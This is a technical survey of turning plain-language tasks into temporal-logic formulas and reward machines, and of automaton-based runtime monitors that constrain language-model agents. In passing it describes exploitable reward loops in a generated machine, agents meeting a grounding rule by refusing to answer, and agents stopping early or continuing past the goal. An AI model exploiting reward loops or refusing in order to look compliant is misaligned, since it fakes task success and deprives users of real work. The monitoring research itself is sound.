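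A diagram might make some mistakes easier to see. The automaton for red → F blue has a transition from its start state directly to acceptance when red is off, which a reader may notice sooner than a missing G. But a reader who checks a formula against only one good path could do the same with a diagram. Human review of generated machines, as in ARM-FM, depends on how well people can read them, which nobody seems to have measured.

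The tasks were also short and artificial. Greenman and colleagues used three lights and formulas with a few operators, and most of their participants were students at two universities. The capture-the-flag specifications had at most 49 symbols. Real specifications are often longer, which should make errors more likely, but their users know the system, can run a model checker and can watch the agent. Model checking does not remove the problem, because it compares the agent with the formula as written. If the designer has left out "always" and the agent ignores every order after the first step, the agent will still pass the check.

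## From natural-language descriptions to reward machines, 2022–2026

Even people with training make many mistakes when they write LTL formulas. Researchers have therefore tried to let a person describe a task in ordinary words while a language model writes the formula or the reward machine. The output can be right in one way and wrong in another, so there are four separate tests to apply:

- Valid form: the formula parses, or the machine has exactly one next state for every input.
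- Same traces: the formula or machine accepts exactly the traces that an expert's reference version accepts.
- Event detection: the labelling function reports the right propositions at each step.
- Intent: the specified task is the one the person had in mind.

A reward machine can match the reference on every trace and still not capture what the requester meant, because the expert who wrote the reference may have misread the request.

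### Translating sentences into LTL

In text-based cooking games, existing agents largely ignored the written instructions. Tuli and colleagues (2022) gave the agent these instructions as LTL formulas so that it could track which ones it had completed. Lang2LTL (2023) translates navigation commands into LTL by first finding the phrases that name places and matching them to known landmarks. The tool nl2spec, also from 2023, shows users which phrase produced each part of the formula and lets them correct the parts one by one.

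The best evidence on current translation accuracy comes from Schön, Banse and colleagues' *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). They counted a translation as correct only if a program found it equivalent to the reference formula. The table gives the share of correct translations. The two large cloud models had one run each.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best fine-tuned small language model |
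|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands, 678 instructions | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Nested formulas about colours, 1,992 sentences | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
| Commands for a mine rover, 599 commands | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% |

Their own translator is a classifier with 421 million parameters that picks answers to set questions instead of generating text. For an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, it answers four questions: whether there is a place to visit, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place each one is. A program then puts the answers into a template to produce F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2, so every output is a valid formula. On the errands and rover commands, the translator takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

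The rover scores are high partly because the commands combine only eleven kinds of requirement. On the colour benchmark, where the test formulas have structures absent from the training data, even the large models got about a quarter of the sentences wrong. A language model paraphrased the rover commands, and Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce.

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) used harder text: requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, with a definition for each proposition. Their system produced a valid formula 93.7% of the time but an equivalent one only 27.8% of the time. Lang2LTL, which was built for navigation commands, scored 2.1%. The best general model reached 15.4%, but the general models tested were all old ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures do not show how well a current model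 would do.

The system also rejects formulas that no run can satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies. These automatic checks miss most errors, and more than half of all outputs passed them but were wrong. The formula red → F blue, which lacks the "always" its designer needed, would also pass, because only some runs satisfy it. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors and found that 41% had an operator in the wrong place, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28% confused "until" with a related operator.

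Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found that on one requirement, models often wrote the "if … then" backwards. For the mine rover, G (person → hold) means the rover holds still whenever a person is nearby. Under the reversed formula, G (hold → person), the rover may drive past people and may not hold still when no one is nearby.

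### Using a generated automaton as a hint

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, use a series of prompts to get an automaton from a GPT model. In their driving example, they tell GPT-3.5-Turbo that it is an expert in American traffic rules and ask how to turn right at an intersection. They then ask it to match the steps in its answer to a list of propositions, such as "green light" and "pedestrian", and to name the states and transitions.

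The agent uses this automaton to narrow its search for a reward machine, not as its task. It still gets its rewards from the environment and looks for the smallest reward machine that explains them, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, but it considers only machines that never give a positive reward for a trace the automaton rejects.

The two runs "office" (no reward) and "coffee, office" (reward 1 at the end) left 16 possible two-state machines. Suppose the language model supplies an automaton that accepts a trace only if it ends at the office after an earlier coffee. This automaton would rule out the machines that reward a second visit to the office without coffee, and those that reward a second coffee. That would leave four machines, without another run by the robot.

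If the automaton also required mail, it would reject "coffee, office", which earned a reward. The algorithm would then add this counterexample to the prompt and request a new automaton. It stops after a set number of requests and can ignore an automaton that contradicts the rewards, so a bad automaton wastes time but does not change the task.

This check is weaker than a test for the same traces. An automaton that accepts everything would pass it but be useless as a hint. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that agents converged 30% faster in two case studies. The method also needs an environment that already gives the right reward, so it cannot replace writing that reward.

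### ARM-FM: generating the machine and its detectors

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, use a language model to write the whole specification, without demonstrations or an existing machine. The model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and it produces three things:

- a reward machine with intermediate rewards
- a Python function for each event, which checks whether the event has occurred
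- a short text instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key"

A generator model drafts a reward machine, and a critic model checks it for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator then revises the draft. A person can replace the critic in any round. GPT-4o wrote the machines for most experiments.

In the DoorKey task, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The generated machine has four transitions that change its state:

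| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | The agent has the key | 0.2 | $u_1$ |
| $u_1$ | The door is open | 0.3 | $u_2$ |
| $u_1$ | The agent no longer has the key | −0.2 | $u_0$ |
| $u_2$ | The agent is at the goal | 1 | $u_3$ |

The function for "has the key" reads the simulator's internal state to check what the agent is carrying. This is exact, but it would not work on a robot that has only a camera. Code can also depend on one map. In another task, the function for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns.

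The policy receives the environment state and an embedding of the current instruction. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one, even in a different task. The agent's reward is the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's.

The table summarises the main results, which average three training runs.

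| Environment | Compared with | Result | Human help with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, DoorKey at several sizes | Deep Q-learning, with and without a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself | Higher reward at every size | None |
| MiniGrid, three harder tasks with keys and doors | The same | Near-perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress | Advice on intermediate rewards for one task |
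| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft, where the agent must mine a diamond | PPO without a reward machine | Completed the whole sequence, while PPO made minimal progress | None |
| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks | The same learning algorithm with a reward only for success | Higher success rates on most tasks | A person rescaled the rewards |

These baselines had no information about the subtasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not compare the generated machines with handwritten ones, and in Meta-World they replaced the benchmark's hand-designed intermediate rewards with a single reward for success. The experiments therefore show that a generated machine is much better than none, but not how it compares with one written by an expert.

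Human help also mattered in some tasks. In another MiniGrid task, the first machine did not account for the agent dropping its key, and a person had to point this out. In Meta-World, the original rewards led the robot to grasp an object but not move it.

The machines printed in the paper still have some faults. The paper's proof that the extra rewards preserve the best policy requires that no loop in the machine have a positive total reward. In the Meta-World machine, the robot gets 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, and loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its start state. The robot can repeat this loop for a net reward of 0.2 each time. The Craftium machine lists rewards for wood, stone, iron and a diamond, but attaches all four to the transition out of the start state, which only wood can trigger. As printed, it rewards only wood. The agent learned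 the full sequence, so the training code probably handled the rewards differently.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained single policies on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world with many combinations of rules and goals. These policies needed the machine's rewards to have enough to learn from, and the text instructions to identify the current subgoal. In another test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a new one made of familiar subgoals without further training. This test covered only one composite task, so it doesn't show how often such transfer succeeds.

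To test the generation step separately, the researchers had open-weight models of different sizes write reward machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and one model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing machines than at writing the code for events. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, graded all the answers. It wrote none of them, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the best performers. Its verdicts are also weaker evidence than a program's comparison of traces, because a model that reads a machine can overlook a bad run.

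### RM-VLM: detecting events from images

RM-VLM, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, detects events from images, without needing access to the simulator's internal state. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model decides which propositions are true. The experiments used Gemma-4-31B for both tasks.

The language model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one list of propositions for them. For each task, it then writes several small machines, one for each part that the agent can do independently, and a program combines them. The prompts include physical facts the researchers wrote for each environment, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open.

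Parac, Ardon and colleagues generated reward machines for twelve tasks, ten times each, and compared them with machines written by experts. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine and the expert's had the same minimal accepting event sequences up to length 15. The other six machines were malformed, for instance because two transitions could apply at once. When the model received the expert's propositions, it succeeded in all 120 runs. When it had to write one large machine instead of several small ones, it succeeded in 87.

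The comparison relies partly on the language model under test, because the propositions it generates can differ from the expert's and it first had to rewrite them in the expert's terms.

### Using prior knowledge to correct the detector

Because detection errors can put the machine in the wrong state, RM-VLM keeps a belief over machine states. It adds two things to independent updating. Its machines include preconditions that the task does not mention, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it, and its update takes account of which propositions can be true together:

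$$b_t(u') \;\propto\; \sum_{u} b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\sigma \,:\, \delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} P(\sigma \mid u)\; P(\hat\sigma_t \mid \sigma)$$

Here $\hat\sigma_t$ is the set of propositions the detector reports, and $\sigma$ is a set that might actually be true. $P(\sigma \mid u)$ is the probability of $\sigma$ when the machine is in state $u$, before the agent sees the report. $P(\hat\sigma_t \mid \sigma)$ is the probability of the report if $\sigma$ is true. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

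Suppose the task is to reach a red object on a grid of 64 cells. Six cells contain an object, one for each combination of three colours and two shapes. The detector reports a true proposition 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so whenever "red" is true, a shape proposition is also true.

| Detector's report | Weight for "not there yet" | Weight for "done" | Belief that the task is done |
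|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.037 | 0.002 | 6% |
| Red and circle | 0.002 | 0.011 | 84% |

A method that trusted each label would end the task after either report. The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. If reaching red is worth 1, the agent receives about 0.06 after the first report in the table and 0.84 after the other. If later evidence lowers the belief that the agent has reached red, the agent loses part of this reward.

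Like independent updating, this update treats errors at different steps as independent, so repeated misreadings of the same view can still mislead it.

### What the trained agents achieved

Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained the agents on fixed recordings, with five training runs per task. The table compares RM-VLM with two methods that use a vision-language model to judge the whole task. In one, the model estimates progress in each image, and in the other, it identifies when the agent finished. The last column shows RM-VLM with correct labels. Scores are success rates, except for the repeating task, where a score of 1 means the agent completed as many cycles as with correct labels.

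| Task | Better of the two vision-only rewards | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same, repeatedly | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: all six objects, by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid: three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
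| Robot arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot arm: put a cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot arm: the same, and open the window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: pick up three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D room: pick up all six objects, by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: three balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3D room: a ball, a box, then another ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

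RM-VLM averaged 0.83 across all twelve tasks. Each vision-only reward scored about 0.2, no better than an agent that only imitated the recordings. In the 3D room, giving RM-VLM correct labels made almost no difference, so its failures there came from learning the policy, not from detecting events.

Vision-only rewards do badly partly because a single image often does not show which stages are complete. For the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", Parac, Ardon and colleagues had the model estimate progress along perfect runs. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. When they split each run at the triangle, as a reward machine does automatically, and had the model judge the two parts separately, the correlation rose to 0.99.

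The new belief update mattered most for the robot arm, where detection was least reliable:

| Robot-arm task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Full belief update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open both | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Cube in the drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

This comparison changes two things at once, because the full update also used machines with extra states for preconditions such as "unlocked". With these states, a false report of an open drawer could not end the task while the drawer was still locked.

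A test on the grid separates the two effects, because all methods used the same machine there. The researchers flipped 2% of the correct labels at random in the task with all six objects. The full update succeeded in 79% of runs, compared with 55% for trusting each label and 0% for independent updating. However, the full update needs a roughly correct estimate of the detector's error rate. With 5% of labels flipped, it succeeded in 52% of runs when it had the true rate and in none when it assumed twice that rate. Estimating the rate requires some recordings with correct labels.

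No experiment by Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the whole chain from a sentence to a trained policy. They trained policies with propositions, machines and priors that experts had written. The 114 equivalent machines suggest that generated machines would often work as well, but the generated propositions may be easier or harder to detect. On the grid, for example, the language model wrote one proposition for each of the six objects, whereas the expert used three colours and two shapes. The reported detection accuracy is for the expert's propositions. ARM-FM did train policies from descriptions, but with code that read the simulator's state and sometimes with human help.

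### One instruction through all four tests

The main studies measured different things:

| Study | Valid form | Same traces | Event detection | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | Invalid formulas counted as errors | 73% to 97% for the large models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Quansah and Bonnah | 94% | 28% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | A language model judged the machines | No formal comparison | A language model judged the code | People corrected some machines |
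| Parac, Ardon and colleagues | 114 of 120 | 114 of 120 | 86% to over 99%, depending on the environment | Not tested |

One of the instructions for RM-VLM's robot arm is "Close the open drawer and window, then re-engage both locks." The language model generated ten reward machines for this instruction, and all ten had a valid form.

All ten also accepted the same traces as the expert's machine. When the model had to write a single large machine, none of the ten did. A single machine has to accept every permitted order of events, and there are six if the robot only has to close each item before locking it.

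The problem in this task was event detection. The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, while always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%. A small network trained to imitate the model's labels then supplied the labels for training and testing. Its published accuracy figures imply that it reported an open window in 38% of the images where the window was open and in about 30% of those where it was not, so its reports contained almost no information. The success rate was 0.53, compared with 0.97 with correct labels. Detection accuracy alone does not determine success, however, because a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same unreliable labels, though it did worse on the two cube tasks.

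The expert's own propositions may not capture the instruction's intent. They include "the window is fully open" but not "the window is closed", and the question for the vision-language model specifies that a partly open window does not count as open. If the machine treats "not fully open" as closed, the robot can complete the task by sliding the window halfway and locking it, which few people who gave this instruction would accept. A generated machine with the same fault would still match the reference, and even a perfect detector would not reveal the problem.

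The word "then" is ambiguous too. The prompt tells the language model to write separate machines for independent parts of a task. If the drawer and the window have separate machines, the robot may lock the drawer before it has closed the window. On a strict reading, both must be closed before either is locked. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) expect plain-language objectives to replace hand-designed rewards, but even they accept in *The End of Reward Engineering* that such instructions can have several meanings. Someone would have to show the person a locked drawer beside an open window, or a window locked halfway, and ask whether the robot had done what they wanted to find out which meaning applies here.

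## Automata as task conditions for language-model agents, 2023–2026

A reward machine's state records how much of the task is done, and its terminal states end the run. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, usually gets its task as a prompt, such as "bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations". The model has to work out from the growing text of the run what it has already done, what it must still avoid and when to stop. Since 2023, researchers have added automata and temporal formulas to such agents, mostly to enforce rules about how the agent works and far less often to test whether it has finished the task.

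### Recognising the end of a task

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured stopping separately from acting. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only first-person images, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each run with a report. A program compared the report with the simulator's hidden state.

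| Model | Task condition true at the end | True and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |

Doubao and InternVL were about equally good at the tasks themselves, but InternVL often continued past the goal until it ran out of steps. Feedback on whether each action had worked helped models complete more tasks, but it did not fix the reporting problem in every model. A reward machine in the same simulator could read the hidden state through its labelling function, whereas these agents had to do the labelling themselves from images.

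The problem also occurs in desktop software. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), 17.6% of GPT-5's partly completed attempts involved stopping too early, continuing without effect or repeating an action. In one Excel run, an agent created a new sheet and then kept adding more. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested newer models on robot manipulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly assessed its own result at the end more often than the models it was compared with, even when it had failed the task. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim about the outcome in 70 of 75 attempts, often because its budget ran out first.

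### A safety chip for robots

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, monitor a robot agent with an automaton. A designer states safety constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Events are changes in facts such as "the fridge is open", which the simulator supplied in the main experiments. The monitor blocks any action that would leave the automaton unable to accept, and GPT-4 adds an explanation to the agent's prompt so that the agent can replan. Unlike a shield for a reinforcement learner, the monitor does not check whether the environment will let the robot meet its obligations later.

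The monitor also checks the agent's decision to stop. In one example, a robot was told to put a book on a shelf. The constraints required it to visit a statue at some point after passing through the hallway and to deliver some mail after shelving the book. The robot shelved the book and declared itself done, but the monitor did not let it stop until it had met both obligations. The monitor therefore enforces actions the robot must eventually take when these are included in the constraints. The task itself ("deliver the book") is not written as a formula, so the language model still decides whether the book has been delivered.

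The table shows results for 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. "Safe" means that the agent broke no constraint.

| Agent | Rules about rooms: success | Rules about rooms: safe | Rules about objects: success | Rules about objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
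| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rates follow from the design, because the monitor enforced the same formulas that defined a violation and the simulator supplied correct facts. Enforcement barely reduced success when the formulas were right, which is a more informative result. Unchecked translations reduced both success and safety, so the expert's check matters, though Greenman and colleagues found in a survey that experts can also misread formulas.

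On a physical robot with up to ten constraints, the agent with the safety chip was again safe in every run, while an agent with the constraints in its prompt was safe in 34% of runs. With more than five constraints, the prompted agent was never safe. All these agents used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the gap could be much smaller with a current model.

### Rules for plans and tool calls

*Formal-LLM* (2024) restricts a language model's plans with a pushdown automaton (one with a stack). The model receives a plain-language description of the automaton's status and chooses among the permitted steps. The automaton ensures that the plan is valid and executable, but not that it is a good one.

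*AgentSpec* (2025) lets users and organisations write rules that consist of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation when an agent starts a financial transaction above a set amount. Such a rule restricts an action but does not define when the task is complete. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with tool-using agents are rules of this kind, which examine one call or prompt at a time. Enforcing a rule such as "send no email after opening a confidential file" requires memory of earlier calls, which an automaton or a temporal formula provides. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) and *MENTOR* (2026) also present systems that supervise sequences of actions.

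In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write temporal rules over an agent's log of tool calls. Each event is a call with its arguments and result, so the log supplies most of the labels. A program derives the benchmark's rules from a correct run, but in real use domain experts would have to write them.

The system blocks any call that would definitely break a rule. The gentler version warns the agent but lets it repeat the call. The stricter one ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Compliance is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. With warnings, it rose for five of seven models (from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and fell slightly for the other two. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points. Ending runs early left three models less compliant than with no enforcement, because they lost the chance to recover.

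Agents that follow the rules more closely do not always complete more tasks. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.87 versus 0.74) but gave the right answer less often (43% versus 94%). Another rule required every name, file path or number in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output, which an agent can satisfy by refusing to answer. Under a stricter prompt to rely only on retrieved evidence, the two larger models satisfied this rule more often, but most of the additional compliant answers were refusals.

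### Obligations without a deadline

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) monitor agents by progression, the formula rewriting that LTL2Action uses. A language model labels the events at each step, and a program rewrites the formula and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or undecided. The researchers took the rules for one of their three test environments from a planning competition and translated the rules for the other two into LTL by hand.

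Even small labelling models combined with progression detected violations in logs of agents' actions better than large models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged the whole log. Giving the large models correct labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the order of events. In a separate test of the pattern "A, and later B", smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models remained accurate at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but with more complex formulas they also got worse as the gap grew.

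Alamdari and colleagues also try to prevent violations. Their system samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within three steps. If the risk is high, it picks the best of five outputs, reminds the agent of the unmet part of the formula, or hands control to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without a significant loss in task performance.

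A monitor with these three verdicts does not flag a run that ends with an obligation unmet. Under the rule "every invoice must eventually be paid", or G (invoice → F paid), an unpaid invoice adds F paid to the rewritten formula. If the agent then stops, the verdict is "undecided", because LTL over infinite traces always allows for a later payment. Under finite-trace semantics, the same run violates the rule. A monitor can therefore enforce an achievement condition only if it treats the agent's decision to stop as the end of the trace, as the safety chip does. Elkoussy and Perez check "eventually" rules only after the run, so their system can report a missing step but cannot use those rules to keep the agent working.

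Someone also has to define when a task is finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping when a function called "goalMet" is false, which leaves the difficult task of defining the goal to whoever writes the function. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a finite-state machine controls agents that set up engineering simulations. The agents that define the problem and write the plan reach the "accept" state only when an engineer approves their work.

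The experiments with the safety chip, AgentLTL and progression measured compliance with rules about how to do the task and scored success separately. None of them tested using a formula for the whole task to decide when the agent should stop.

### Training on temporal rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used compliance as part of the reward for fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The compliance score made up half of the reward, answer correctness a quarter, and similarity to a correct run a quarter.

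| Test tasks | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains cannot be credited to the temporal rules alone, because the other half of the reward trained the model to produce the right answers and steps. The experiment used one model and artificial arithmetic tools, and the trained model still failed every task with branches inside nested loops. A weighted score can also be high despite a serious omission. If a medical procedure has ten equally weighted rules, an agent that skips only the check for dangerous drug interactions scores 0.9.

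### What reward alone teaches about task state

An agent that isn't given an automaton might still learn to track the task state internally. Allchin tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), using automata hidden from the agent. At each step, a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees the symbols but never the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the run ends in an accepting state.

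In the "parity" task, the run must contain an even number of 1s. An agent that keeps track always wins if it controls the last step, and wins half the time otherwise, so its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67% of this optimum. For any known automaton, Allchin calculates the best possible success rate from state $q$ with $r$ steps left as

$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, \mathbb{E}_a\, V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

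where $p$ is the chance that the agent controls a step, δ is the transition function and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over random symbols.

A second measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. A recurrent network trained directly to predict the state did so perfectly, so any failure under reinforcement learning was not due to the network's capacity.

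With A2C, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent did no better than random play on parity, and the probe found almost no trace of the state. Five times as much training did not help. PPO, a stronger algorithm, did better, but its results declined on tasks that required counting with more states:

| States in the counter | Reward, as a share of the optimum | State information, relative to a network also trained to predict the state |
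|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99% |
| 5 | 72% | 52% |
| 7 | 65% | 61% |
| 11 | 46% | 31% |

Allchin suggests that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. In parity, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about earlier choices unless the agent reacts to what came after them. Potential-based shaping calculated from the true state largely solved the problem on parity. The probe then recovered about as much state information as it did from a network trained to predict the state. Reward machines provide the same kind of shaping.

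Allchin then tested 153 random automata. In 103 of them, no symbol led two different states to the same next state, so the agent could never safely forget its past. The agent failed to learn the state in 86 of these 103 and in 20 of the other 50. It earned at least 85% of the optimal reward in only 2 of these 106 failures, so it rarely earned high reward without knowing the state. On the task "end with 1000", the agent earned only 41% of the optimum even though the probe could decode the state well.

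A reach-avoid automaton always belongs to the easier group, because other states lead into its *done* state and no transitions lead out. The seven automata that Allchin extracted from real business and hospital records also belong to this group, and the agent could learn all of them. But belonging to the group does not guarantee success, as the agent failed in 20 of 50 cases.

### The trial on Qwen2.5

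Allchin also ran a small trial on Qwen2.5 language models, with each step written as tool output. The models had to answer with a single action, without writing down any reasoning. Versions with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the state, recovered 48% to 62% of the possible state information on counting tasks with eight steps, but only 13% to 25% with 24 steps, where larger models did no better.

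Training on reward gave unstable results. On a five-state counter, PPO produced no lasting improvement in three runs. On a seven-state counter where the agent controlled 80% of the steps, five of six runs came close to the optimum. Four of those five then collapsed to 13% of the optimum, below the 18% for random play, and the fifth fell back to its earlier level. In two collapsed runs that Allchin probed, the state was still partly readable, so the collapse was not simply a loss of state information. No run combined high reward with an unreadable state.

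Allchin calls the trial a feasibility check. It used one family of small models from 2024, and each fine-tuning result came from a single run. The ban on written reasoning also matters, because an agent could otherwise keep the task state in its text by writing, for example, "coffee collected, office next".
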